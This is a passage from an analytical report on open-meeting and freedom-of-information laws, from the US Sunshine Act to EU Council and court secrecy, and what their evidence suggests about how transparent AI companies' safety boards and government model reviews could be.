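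These agencies must normally announce each meeting a week ahead and let anyone watch, though spectators have no right to speak. The U.S. Code defines a meeting as deliberations among enough members to act for the agency, if those deliberations "determine or result in" official business. An agency may close all or part of a meeting on any of ten grounds.

| Ground | What the agency may protect |
|---|---|
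| 1 | Properly classified information on defense or foreign policy |
| 2 | Matters that concern only its internal personnel rules |
| 3 | Information that another statute exempts from disclosure |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| 5 | Discussions that accuse someone of a crime or formally censure them |
| 6 | Personal privacy |
| 7 | Law enforcement investigations |
| 8 | Regulators' reports on financial institutions |
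| 9 | Information that, if it came out early, could cause financial speculation, endanger a bank or seriously frustrate a proposed action |
| 10 | Its subpoenas, its lawsuits and its formal rulings in particular cases |

None of the listed grounds protects candor in general. As ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act* explains, the Freedom of Information Act shields internal advice and discussion, but the Sunshine Act is meant to make as much of the members' deliberation public as possible. In 1989 a federal court refused to let an advisory commission use the equivalent of ground 9 to close a meeting so that its members could speak candidly. An agency can therefore close a meeting to protect a company's trade secret, but not just to let its members admit that they are unsure.

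To close a meeting, a majority of all the members must also vote for it on the record, and the agency's chief lawyer must certify that the law allows it. The agency must usually keep a full transcript or recording and release whatever the ten grounds for closure don't cover. Agencies mostly follow the rules. *Information Disclosure* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, checked 47 meetings from 1986 and found that 43 met the notice rules and 46 had a record of the proceedings.

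The penalties for breaking the Act are weak. A judge can order an agency to release a transcript or to obey the law in future, but, according to ACUS, no court has ever reversed an agency's decision because of a violation.

### How the Supreme Court defined a meeting

The US Supreme Court, in *FCC v. ITT World Communications, Inc.* (1984), gave agencies more freedom to talk in private. Three of the FCC's seven members at the time had attended conferences with European and Canadian regulators, hoping to persuade the Europeans to accept new American competitors in overseas telecommunications. ITT, one of three American companies already in that market, sued to have the sessions opened to the public. The three members were too few to act for the whole FCC, but they were a quorum of its Telecommunications Committee, which could approve certain applications on the FCC's behalf.

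The Court ruled unanimously for the FCC. It pointed out that earlier drafts of the Act had covered any discussion about agency business, and that Congress had narrowed the wording to allow preliminary talks. A discussion counts as a meeting only if it focuses enough on particular proposals that members are likely to form "reasonably firm positions." A committee's discussion counts only if it deals with something the committee has formal authority to decide.

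The first test is hard to apply in advance, because people often don't know whether a conversation will settle their views. Suppose the researcher with six strange test runs briefed a government commission on AI. Its members could probably hear her in private, since the Act doesn't cover gatherings to receive information. But if they began to argue about whether the runs should delay the launch, they would be holding a meeting, and the Act wouldn't protect the privacy of the frank exchange that might resolve her worry.

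### Whether the Act could reach a review of AI models

The Sunshine Act almost certainly doesn't apply to the government's 2026 review of frontier models, because a single person heads each of the main bodies publicly known to be involved, including the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director. An interagency committee probably wouldn't be covered either, because the Senate would have confirmed its members to their own posts and not to the committee.

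A White House council might be different. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Act covered the Council on Environmental Quality, even when it was advising the president, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. Council on Envtl. Quality*. In 1985 the same court held that the Act did not cover the Council of Economic Advisers, because it wasn't an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. A council with power to approve or block models would look more like an agency than a council that only gave advice.

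Congress could also create an AI commission with several Senate-confirmed members. The commission could still close much of its work, using ground 1 for classified hacking tests and ground 4 for an unreleased product. If it decided on each model through a formal hearing, ground 10 would let it deliberate on every case in private. But it would have to vote to close each discussion and keep a record, and it would struggle to close a general debate about how safe a model should be before release.

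The Act doesn't bind private companies, and applying its rules to AI developers would have odd results. Under the Supreme Court's reading, such a law might not cover either OpenAI's chief executive, who decides alone, or its Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. At Anthropic, two people made the decision together under the May 2025 policy, so any serious conversation between them about a launch would have counted as a meeting. Google DeepMind's governance body, which has to approve a safety case, is closer to the kind of body Congress meant to cover.

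### Deciding without a meeting

Members of an agency can avoid a meeting through notation voting, in which staff circulate documents and each member votes separately on paper. A federal appeals court allowed this in 1978. When researchers surveyed 32 agencies for a 2014 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, 14 said they settled more than 75% of matters this way.

Much of an agency's business is routine, and a matter that nobody disputes doesn't need a meeting, so the figure doesn't show that 14 agencies were hiding their hardest decisions. ACUS also gave no figure for the years before the Act, when agencies may already have voted on paper to save time. Still, the survey shows that agencies can make most of their decisions outside meetings even when a law opens every meeting to the public.

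Members can also talk in groups smaller than a quorum. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, any two members can talk freely, so the chair can call the other four in turn and know the result before the public meeting starts. Where the law bars even two members from talking, they can send their staff to negotiate. A commission can therefore argue through aides, bargain in pairs and vote on paper without breaking the law.

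### A commission whose members could not talk

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) rules on disputes over workplace safety citations. It has three members, and two make a quorum, according to the U.S. Code's *Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. Its work resembles that of an appeals court, so it can use ground 10 to deliberate in private. OSHRC says in its regulations that it has closed almost all its meetings, in whole or in part, for this reason.

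The difficulty begins when the members write their opinion after the meeting. Judges on an appeals court circulate drafts, narrow a ruling to win over a colleague and sometimes change sides. At OSHRC, any two members are a quorum, so a phone call between two members about a draft can count as a new meeting. To hold it lawfully in private, they would have to announce it, vote on the record to close it, get a lawyer's certificate and keep minutes. The Act has a faster procedure for agencies that can close most of their meetings, but it also requires a recorded vote and minutes. As of 2014, no court had settled whether emails counted too.

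A former deputy general counsel of OSHRC, writing for the Cato Institute, says the Act led commissioners to send staff lawyers to discuss cases instead of visiting or calling one another. The president had chosen the commissioners for their expertise and the Senate had confirmed them, but now staff whom nobody had confirmed did the negotiating. The public gained nothing, because it would not have heard the commissioners' conversations anyway.

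This account comes from one insider who wants the law changed, and remarks from a former commissioner and a current employee support it. But a 2013 study for ACUS described the same problem, which results from the commission's size. A three-member safety board would have the same problem if an open-meeting law defined a meeting by quorum.

### What officials told ACUS

ACUS has examined the Act three times. In 1984, after commissioning a study by David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas, it concluded that the Act had made decisions less collegial, meaning that members less often worked out a decision together by answering one another's arguments. According to ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in public, and in some agencies they had turned to one-on-one talks, memos,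 messages through staff and notation voting. This tended to weaken the members as a group relative to their own staff and chair. Congress had expected the initial awkwardness of public discussion to pass, but it hadn't.

Members of the public also complained to ACUS that agencies closed meetings on technical grounds, and that discussions in open meetings were sometimes too thin to follow. These complaints fit with the earlier ones, because if agency members have already had the real argument through their aides, spectators will learn little from an open meeting.

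The next review began in 1995 with a letter from Steven Wallman, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and commissioners from other agencies. They supported the Act's purpose but said it discouraged creative discussion. Hernandez reports in *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* that ACUS set up a special committee, which met commissioners and journalists in open sessions and held a public hearing. The committee agreed that the Act needed adjusting. ACUS then lost its funding, so its full membership never considered the committee's proposals.

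By 2014 ACUS was operating again, and its researchers surveyed the agencies. Officials repeated many of the old frustrations, including doubts about whether they could brainstorm in private, but they said they could generally do their work under the Act. ACUS recommended that agencies post documents before meetings, consider webcasts and publish short summaries of what they had decided by notation, but it did not ask Congress to change the Act.

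The 2014 finding is less reassuring than it sounds, since agencies can live with the Act partly because so much of their business falls outside it. ACUS also warned that agencies could not function effectively without any notation voting.

Most of this evidence comes from officials describing themselves, and officials have an interest in privacy. The commissioners who wrote in 1995 had chosen to complain, so their views may not be typical. Nobody compared the same agency's private discussions before and after the Act, as economists could do with the Fed. Commissioners' reports that discussion got worse also don't show that decisions did, and ACUS admitted in 1984 that it had no accepted way to measure the quality of decisions. *Governing in the Sunshine* (2014), a study of public university boards, likewise called it impossible to establish the precise effects of so many different state laws.

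Officials' accounts are more reliable on where they had their conversations. They described the same ways of avoiding open meetings in 1984 and in 1995, and the survey of notation voting confirms that one of them is common. ACUS noted in 1997, in a passage the Cato Institute quotes, that even representatives of the press, the Act's strongest defenders, accepted that members were generally reluctant to discuss substance in public. It is fair to conclude that the Act moved some deliberation out of the meeting, but it is unknown how much it moved or how much this harmed the decisions.

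### Do freedom-of-information laws stop people writing things down?

A law that opens records instead of meetings could have a similar effect if officials stopped keeping records. Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which came into force in 2005, is the best-studied case. Tony Blair, whose government introduced it, later said it made people cautious about recording frank discussions. Researchers call this the chilling effect.

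*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) was the first systematic evaluation of any country's freedom-of-information law. Two related projects covered local government and Parliament. In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell looked back on all three projects and reported that they had "looked hard" for a chilling effect and could find none. They said government records had become worse because email and mobile phones had made record-keeping more chaotic.

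A parliamentary committee that reviewed Britain's freedom of information (FoI) law in 2012 was slightly more cautious. It had little evidence, but thought the most senior policymakers might have a problem, "at least of perception," according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*. Gus O'Donnell, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, told the committee that officials would find ways around the law. "You basically find a medium which is not covered by FoI," he said in evidence quoted by Civil Service World, adding that ministers' mobile phone bills went up.

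Later evidence partly supports O'Donnell. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, still sees no sign of a chill among ordinary officials, who told researchers they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, but he sees signs of it among senior politicians. In Northern Ireland, an inquiry into a costly renewable heating scheme found that people had deliberately not kept records of meetings, to frustrate freedom of information requests. During the pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues he was deleting their group's messages because a request could capture them.

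These cases show that the chilling effect, which Worthy and Hazell called a myth, does occur, but a handful of scandals can't show how common it is. Researchers will struggle to count conversations that people took care not to record. Still, the difference between officials and ministers is plausible. A missing file can hurt an official's career, while a minister may have more to fear from what the file contains. At an AI company under a disclosure rule, test engineers might keep good records while executives switch to phone calls, especially since companies already have legal reasons to be careful about what they write.

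The British findings also come from a law that protects policy discussions. In the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript* (2016), a witness said that the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed requests, had upheld secrecy for such discussions in 83% of the previous year's cases. British officials could therefore write frankly and expect most of what they wrote to stay private. We can learn little from their behavior about how a safety board would act if it knew its minutes would be published in three months.

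### Closing the loopholes

Defenders of the Sunshine Act say that officials who evade it should change their behavior. Lucy Dalglish, a lawyer who spoke for journalists at the 1995 hearing, urged ACUS not to alter the law to suit people it might offend or intimidate. Reginald Stuart, then president of the Society of Professional Journalists, said the trouble came from people who did not want to respect the law. They had reason to be wary, because the officials asking for more privacy were the ones the law existed to expose. A rule that is relaxed whenever people avoid it also would not last long.

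Courts have rejected some of the reasons agencies give for closing meetings. In July 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a series of open budget meetings, then voted unanimously to close them, according to the ruling published by Justia. It relied on the part of ground 9 that protects proposed actions. Common Cause, a campaign group, sued, and in 1982 an appeals court held that this ground did not cover budget discussions. The ruling helped people who wanted to attend, but a judge can't make commissioners have their real argument in an open meeting.

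From 1977 the same commission also used a stricter definition of a meeting, which covered any discussion among three or more commissioners, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. After the Supreme Court's ruling in the ITT case, it adopted the looser definition, and an appeals court upheld the change in 2000. The commission evidently wanted more room for private discussion, but we can't infer from its choice of rule how much frank discussion it had under either one.

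OSHRC is a better test because it is too small for its members to use the loophole for private talks. If the defenders were right, its commissioners would have held their discussions in announced meetings. According to the insider, they had their lawyers talk to each other instead.

British ministers used private email for government business, and the law now covers those emails. By the pandemic, much of government was using WhatsApp for its work. The Information Commissioner found in 2022 that health officials were not using such channels to avoid the law, but the effect on the record was much the same as if they had been.

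Strict rules can also discourage officials from asking for advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many outside groups that advise the government to meet in public. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* reports that six of 19 agencies had decided at least eight times in three years not to seek outside views, for fear of lawsuits under the Act. Eight is a small number, and most of the agencies did not think the law stopped them from consulting the public. But a government office with 30 days to review a dangerous model might well not consult an outside scientist if doing so carried a legal risk.

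Tighter rules seem to work best on actions that leave a record. An auditor can check whether an agency gave notice, held a vote and kept a transcript, as GAO did in 1988, but nobody can easily check whether two members talked in a corridor. A law requiring an AI company to publish how each member of its safety board voted would be fairly easy to enforce, while one banning private conversations before the vote would not.

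The 1995 ACUS committee proposed a trade instead of a stricter rule. For five to seven years, volunteer agencies could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five working days. In return, they would stop using notation voting for important matters and return those decisions to regular open meetings. The summary would name the participants and describe the discussion, so the public would learn more than it does when aides confer by phone. In 2014 ACUS said the idea was still worth testing and that its research had found nothing that would make a trial infeasible.

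## Does an audience turn deliberation into posturing?

Open-meeting laws push some discussion out of meetings, and people may perform for the audience in what remains. Posturing means speaking or voting to impress outsiders rather than to inform or persuade colleagues. Most of the evidence comes from legislatures, where members negotiate constantly and have strong reasons to look good to outsiders.

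### Why firmness pays in public

In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), David Stasavage explained how an audience can reward stubbornness. In his model, two representatives bargain on behalf of their governments. Both know the minimum that each side's public would accept, but the publics don't. Each public worries that its representative may secretly favor the other side. The representatives care about the deal and about whether their publics think they are loyal.

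A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the problem. Suppose half of all representatives are loyal. In 30% of negotiations, the other side can't accept tough terms, so insisting on them would wreck the talks. A loyal representative makes a concession only in those cases, and a disloyal one always does. If the public watches a representative make a concession, then:

P(loyal, given a concession) = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23

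Suppose that in open talks, a negotiator's sensible concession cuts the public's estimate of the chance that she is loyal from 50% to 23%, while refusing would raise it to 100%. Suppose also that the compromise is worth 6 to her and a breakdown is worth nothing. She will wreck the talks by refusing if a perfect reputation for loyalty is worth more than about 7.8 to her, because 7.8 × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 6. Behind closed doors, refusing earns her less credit, because the public sees only the result and can't be sure which side caused a breakdown.

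In Stasavage's model, openness also makes representatives pay more attention to what their public wants. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra breakdowns in negotiations depends on how badly the public needs a deal and how likely its representatives are to betray its interests.

Wanting to look skilled can have a similar effect. In another model, from *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people watching don't know how good their negotiator is at reading the other side. Less skilled negotiators then bargain more aggressively in public than in private, to hide their lack of skill.

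A safety board can face the same problem. If its head of safety agrees to a launch after three more days of tests, outsiders may not know whether the tests resolved her objection or she gave in to the head of product. She would show her loyalty to safety more clearly by demanding a month's delay, even if three days were enough.

### Bargaining in the EU Council

National ministers negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union. Its members have often defended confidentiality by saying that openness would make decisions less efficient. LSE's *The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* (2019) lists several things "less efficient" could mean, including slower decisions, less room to compromise, trouble carrying out a law that a government had opposed, and officials who stop putting things in writing. Researchers have studied different effects, so their findings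 conflict less than they seem to.

Cross's *Striking a pose* found that governments took more extreme positions at the start of negotiations when they knew outsiders could see them, as Stasavage's model would suggest. But a government can open with an extreme demand and still settle for something reasonable.

Hagemann and Franchino (2016) looked at how negotiations ended and argued in *Transparency vs efficiency?* that a public record can make agreement easier. In their model, a government proposes an amendment to a law. A strong government will block the law if it doesn't get the amendment. A weak one will support the law anyway, but wants the other governments to think it is strong. The others can't tell which kind it is.

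A weak government gets *a* if the others accept its amendment and *r* if it supports the law without one. Drafting the amendment costs it *d*, and taking a tough public position that it doesn't mean costs it *c* in reputation. Bluffing can pay only if:

*c* < *a* − *r* − *d*

Suppose *a* is 10, *r* is 6 and *d* is 1, so a weak government can gain by bluffing if *c* is below 3. A remark to reporters after a meeting is easy to back away from, so *c* might be only 1. Suppose also that 60% of the governments proposing amendments are weak, and that the governments responding to them value the original law at 8, the amended law at 4 and no law at 0. In the model, weak governments bluff two-thirds of the time, and the responding governments reject half of the demands they hear. In 20% of negotiations they reject a demand from a government that meant it, and the law fails. If official records raise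 *c* to 4, weak governments stop bluffing, and no negotiation fails because the responding governments can believe the remaining demands and accept them.

Publicity has opposite effects in these two models partly because the audiences differ. In Stasavage's model, the public can't tell a wise concession from a betrayal. In Hagemann and Franchino's model, the most important audience is the other negotiators, who will meet the same government again and remember whether it was bluffing. The official record also reveals much less than a broadcast of every exchange would, because it covers only positions on laws.

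Hagemann and Franchino compared their predictions with Council records from 1999 to 2014, when the EU began publishing more of those records. The average time from proposal to adoption fell from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 17 months in 2009–2014, even though the Council nearly doubled in size. Governments also disagreed more openly, with at least one voting no or abstaining on about 16% of laws in the first four years and close to 35% in the last four.

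These trends are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that publicity causes gridlock, but they don't show that publicity helped. New members, a new treaty and the eurozone crisis all affected the Council in those years, and EU institutions had agreed to try to pass laws at an earlier stage. Hagemann and Franchino accept that they did not test their predictions in the usual sense.

They also interviewed 23 ministers and senior officials. None thought public records had generally made agreement harder, but several made an exception for important laws that needed unanimous support. Most Council decisions are more technical and need only a qualified majority, which is a large majority weighted by population. A safety board that needed a unanimous vote to launch a dangerous model would face decisions more like those on the important laws than like most Council decisions.

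Ministers may also have protected their negotiations by moving them to meal breaks, when nobody took minutes. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a draft study of the Council's meal breaks from 1990 to 2018, finds that governments used lunches much more often to discuss matters away from the public as formal meetings opened up. Many of those matters were controversial. Council members may therefore have kept reaching agreements partly because the public still couldn't watch some of the hardest bargaining.

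### An experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, ran an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to publicize 144 randomly chosen delegates, and used another 318 as a comparison group. Each of the 144 got a web page with a profile, transcripts and a scorecard, which the newspaper updated daily during the June 2010 session. The scorecard counted the delegate's speeches and questions, and how many questions criticized the government.

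The assembly already published its transcripts, but in files of 200 pages or more, which made it hard to follow what any one person said. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making an existing record easy to use, as a journalist or campaign group might do with a safety board's minutes.

On average, the publicity had no clear effect on how many questions delegates asked ministers or how critical they were. The researchers then checked whether publicity had a larger effect where more people could read the pages, measured by internet subscriptions per 100 residents in each delegate's province. This figure averaged about 1.3 and reached about 8 in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. The table shows the effects their estimates imply.

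| Effect of publicity on a delegate | Province with average internet use | Hanoi or Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to ministers | About zero | 1.2 fewer |
| Share of questions that were critical | About zero | 12 percentage points lower |
| Speeches in debates on bills | About zero | 0.6 more |

Questions to ministers are risky because they can embarrass the government, while speeches on draft laws are safer because they usually deal with technical details. Delegates with large audiences apparently asked fewer questions and gave more speeches. Someone who measured only how much they spoke could have missed this change.

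Anderson disputed this interpretation in *Sunshine works* (2013), written for the World Bank. More than 80% of delegates worked in settings where the same estimates predicted a positive, though not statistically significant, effect. Anderson also pointed to differences between the two groups of delegates before the experiment began. Malesky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assign internet use at random, so the large negative effect may partly reflect something else about the big cities. The average delegate asked only 0.37 questions in the whole session, so a few talkative people could have strongly influenced the result.

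The publicity also hurt delegates' careers. Those with web pages were 10% less likely to win reelection in 2011, mainly because the authorities either dropped them as candidates or put them in districts that were harder to win. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had responded to the pages.

Results were more encouraging in Uganda, which has competitive elections. Malesky and colleagues cite an early analysis of a similar scorecard there, which found that publicized members were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. The contrast suggests that the effect of publicity depends greatly on who can reward or punish the person being watched.

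### Open meetings in US states

US states adopted open-meeting laws at different times, and some legislatures later exempted themselves while city councils and school boards still had to comply. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (Harden and Kirkland, 2020) used these changes to test whether openness caused gridlock. It compared each state with itself over time and with other states, using data on state laws from 1960 to 2018. It found that openness had almost no effect on how many bills legislatures passed, how far apart the parties were, how often members voted with their party, how abruptly budgets changed or whether budgets were late.

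The word "almost" matters because the researchers treated any effect smaller than half a standard deviation as negligible, which is a generous cutoff. But they also calculated that, in the worst plausible case, an average legislature would pass about 107 fewer bills a year, out of 2,147 introduced, and members would vote with their party 4 percentage points more often. The budget results were less precise. The data on party loyalty began only in 1995, after nearly all the laws had passed, so that result depends mostly on the later exemptions.

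Harden and Kirkland provide good evidence that open meetings don't paralyze legislatures, but they didn't measure how frankly members spoke or how good their arguments were. A legislature can pass the same number of bills after a worse discussion. Members could also have moved their bargaining to private dinners, which open-meeting laws are unlikely to prevent.

### Do lobbyists benefit more than citizens?

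In the 1970s the US Congress opened most of its committee meetings and began recording individual votes on many amendments. In *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019), James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argue that these reforms helped lobbyists more than the public. Few citizens have time to follow a committee as it edits a bill, but lobbyists are paid to do it. A lobbyist who can see how members vote also knows whether a donation or threat has worked. D'Angelo and Ranalli compare this with elections, where the secret ballot made it harder to buy votes because buyers could no longer check how people had voted.

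The mechanism is plausible, but much of the evidence from Congress is about timing. Lobbying in Washington grew after the reforms, but in the same decade Congress also gave federal agencies new powers over pollution and workplace safety and rewrote the rules on campaign donations. Companies would therefore have had more reason to lobby, and new ways to do it, even if committees had stayed closed. Because there is only one Congress, nobody can check what would have happened without the reforms.

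Comparing states allows a better test. Kirkland and Harden, in *The Illusion of Accountability*, found a link between open legislatures and more organized interest groups. More groups register to lobby in states with open meetings, and they give more money to sitting politicians, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*. Some groups of residents in those states were less likely to know which party controlled the lower house, although voters there were more satisfied.

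But the same researchers found that state policy matched public opinion equally well whether meetings were open or closed, and that openness did not change how legislators behaved. If so, it is unclear what the lobbyists gained. They may have won favors too small to show up in a broad comparison of policy with public opinion, or paid for access that did them little good. Kirkland and Harden show that open meetings are associated with more lobbying, which supports half of D'Angelo and Ranalli's claim, but nobody has shown as clearly that the extra lobbying changed the laws.

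Secrecy can also help people who want favors. Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants competed to be included in a deal. When they could talk privately, they used those conversations to seek favors from whoever had power. When the researchers made all communication public, participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. A closed safety board might protect an engineer with doubts from the press but still leave her exposed to a private offer from the head of product.

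Investors, large customers, rivals and their lawyers would regularly read an AI company's safety minutes, but few members of the public would. If the minutes showed how each director had voted in a four-to-three decision to delay a model, an investor who wanted it on sale would know which directors to lobby. Publishing the totals without names would make that harder.

### The quality of argument

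An audience may affect what people say even when it doesn't change the result. Jürg Steiner and colleagues (2004), in *Deliberative Politics in Action*, scored speeches in several national parliaments on how fully members justified their demands, whether they appealed to the common good and how respectfully they treated others' arguments. Speakers tended to give fuller justifications in public debates and show more respect in closed committees. Committees are also smaller and meet at an earlier stage, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

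These results fit the idea that an audience has a civilizing effect on the reasons people offer. But a safety board needs its members to respect incomplete arguments as well as to justify their own. When a researcher reports six strange test runs that she can't yet explain, her colleagues have to take the problem seriously, and their respect may then matter more than eloquence.

People can argue unselfishly in private. The EU lobbyists Daniel Naurin studied appealed to the common good even behind closed doors, presumably because they had to persuade officials who cared about it. Likewise, a head of product may argue responsibly in a closed meeting if the board can refuse a launch, but has less need to persuade a board that can only advise.

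People with secure jobs can also play to an audience. Brazil's Supreme Court justices don't face voters and can normally stay until a mandatory retirement age, and they deliberate on live television. *Television and Judicial Behavior* (Felipe Lopes, 2018) found that they wrote longer opinions when their deliberations were televised, and concluded that they were seeking more exposure, much as politicians do. Longer opinions may also be the result of more careful preparation, so their length alone doesn't prove posturing. But the finding suggests that members of a safety board would still care about the cameras even if they were protected from dismissal.

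### How a safety board might posture

Company safety staff don't run for office, so the findings on state legislatures and voters don't apply well to them. The Vietnamese experiment is relevant because delegates depended on party leaders for their nominations, much as OpenAI's safety advisers depend on the company's executives for their one-year appointments. If publicity made an adviser's criticism embarrassing, the executives could decline to reappoint her. Advisers might respond as the delegates apparently did, by speaking at length about technical details and asking fewer awkward questions.

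A company differs from a one-party state because an engineer can leave for a competitor. A public record of her objection might also make it harder to push her out quietly. Publicity is more likely to protect her if someone other than the executives appoints the board, or if a regulator would ask why she left.

The Council's experience somewhat supports publishing final positions, because the same board members will meet again at the next launch and can see who has been consistent. Hagemann and Franchino's argument is weaker for a board whose members rarely bargain over conditions. The Zurich laboratory experiment is also evidence against it, since publishing votes did almost as much harm there as publishing the whole discussion.

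How a board member postures would depend on whom she wants to impress. Someone hoping for a job at a regulator or a safety nonprofit might exaggerate her caution. If she knows the launch will go ahead anyway, she risks little by voting against it, because she will look wise if the model causes a disaster and people may soon forget her vote if it doesn't. The board could discourage this by asking each dissenter what evidence would change her mind, which is hard to answer when the objection is only for show.

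Executives have more reason to exaggerate their confidence. Investors and customers want to hear that the product is safe and will arrive on time, and an executive who has publicly promised a launch date will find it harder to listen to bad news later. On a live broadcast, an executive might say "we have a robust process for investigating anomalies" instead of "we don't understand these six runs." Even if the statement were true, the board would learn nothing from it about the runs.

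A company can also use a warning as marketing. When it announces that its model can break into well-protected software, it warns the public and also tells security firms that the model is very good at finding flaws. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had critical cyber capabilities did both. Such a warning can still be sincere, since an honest company with a dangerous model would have to say much the same thing.

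Hagemann and Franchino's model suggests judging a claim by what a company would lose if it made the claim without meaning it. A company risks little by saying its model is dangerous, so OpenAI's pauses in its work on Astra and its limits on who could use the model's full hacking abilities are better evidence that it took the danger seriously. This evidence isn't conclusive, because limited access can make a product more desirable. An outside assessor can test the claim itself. When Irregular tested Astra, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which a company writing an advertisement would probably have left out.

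## Public hearings with closed deliberation: courts and drug regulators

Courts and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divide a decision into stages and open only some of them, whereas legislatures and commissions mostly choose between opening a meeting and closing it. In court, the public hears the evidence and arguments, and then a judge or jury decides in private. At the FDA, outside experts question a drug's maker, debate and vote in public, and then agency staff decide in private.

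### The open court

The leading English case, *Scott v Scott* (1913), began when Mrs. Scott asked a court to annul her marriage because her husband was impotent. The court heard the evidence in private and granted the annulment. She then sent copies of the transcript to her husband's relatives to defend her reputation, and a judge found her in contempt of court. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that finding, holding that a judge had no power to close a hearing just because the evidence was embarrassing.

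Lord Haldane said that anyone who wanted to exclude the public had to show that justice could not be done otherwise. He gave the example of a lawsuit over a secret manufacturing process, where an open hearing would destroy the secrecy the owner had sued to protect. An AI company could make the same argument about a jailbreak that still works. It would have a much weaker case for hiding a dispute between executives that makes them look careless.

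The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980). A man was facing his fourth trial for the same murder, after an overturned conviction and two mistrials. The defense asked the judge to clear the courtroom, the prosecution didn't object, and two reporters had to leave. The next day the judge threw out the prosecution's evidence and acquitted the defendant. In his written order, he said only that he had acted on "grounds stated to the record."

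The Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the public has a constitutional right to attend criminal trials. A judge who closes a trial must identify an overriding interest and explain it in written findings. The trial judge in this case had made no findings and considered no alternatives. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an audience discourages perjury, misconduct and biased decisions. The right belongs to the public, so the prosecution and defense can't agree to waive it. A company and a government reviewer might likewise both prefer to review a model in private, for different reasons, while the people exposed to the risk have no say.

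### Why jurors and judges confer in private

In 1986 the Supreme Court set two tests for whether other proceedings must be open. They must have traditionally been open, and public access must help them work. Jury deliberation fails both tests. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1933 that if jurors expected the world to read their arguments and ballots, "freedom of debate might be stifled and independence of thought checked." Secrecy also protects jurors from threats and revenge, and it stops the losing side from questioning them until one regrets the verdict.

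Keeping jury deliberations secret lets some bad verdicts stand. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors reported that colleagues had drunk heavily, used cocaine and slept through parts of a fraud trial. The Supreme Court refused to let them testify about this to overturn the verdict. In 2017 it made an exception for cases where a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict. In England and Wales, disclosing a jury's deliberations is usually a crime.

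Jurors generally don't explain their verdicts. Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and on most American and British appeal courts they can also publish dissents, but like jurors they confer in private, and they keep their drafts confidential.

Courts can justify this secrecy because they have other safeguards. The public has already heard the evidence, and the jury may not rely on anything else. Jurors and judges must have no stake in the outcome, and the losing side can usually appeal. Comparing a company's safety board to a jury isn't enough to justify its closed meetings, because the board has none of these protections. Outsiders haven't seen most of its evidence, its members work for the company that wants to sell the model, and nobody outside can appeal.

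### Handling secrets in an open case

Courts try to close only the parts of a case that would reveal a secret. In *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), a judge had closed all seven days of a hearing on wiretap evidence, although the tapes took less than two and a half hours to play. The Supreme Court held that the closure was too broad. To close a hearing, a judge must find that openness would probably harm an overriding interest, close no more than necessary, consider alternatives and record the reasons.

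Similar rules apply to documents. In the federal courts of the western United States, including California, a company that wants to seal a document bearing on the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself. The judge orders a redacted version for the public where possible.

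Judges don't always apply these rules strictly. In its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters reported that judges had sealed evidence on public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product-defect lawsuits over 20 years. In 85% of those cases, it found no explanation for the secrecy. Both sides often agree to seal documents because it makes the case easier to run, so nobody in the courtroom argues for public access.

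Classified evidence is harder to handle, because the person who can't see it may be the defendant. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask to replace a secret document with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. At trial, the substitute must give the defendant "substantially the same ability" to mount a defense as the original would. If it doesn't, and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge.

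British courts sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, had to be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates.

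The table shows what each method costs the people it excludes.

| Method | Who is excluded | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed document | The public | The chance to check any part of the ruling that depends on it, or to learn of a danger it describes |
| Redacted version | The public | The missing details; they have to trust the judge about the gaps |
| Closed session | The public | The chance to see how a witness handled questions |
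| Substitute for classified evidence | The defendant, and sometimes the defense lawyers | The chance to challenge the original's wording, context and source |
| Special advocate | One side and its usual lawyers | The chance to answer specific claims, for instance with an alibi |
| State secrets privilege | The side that needs the evidence | The evidence itself, and sometimes the whole case |

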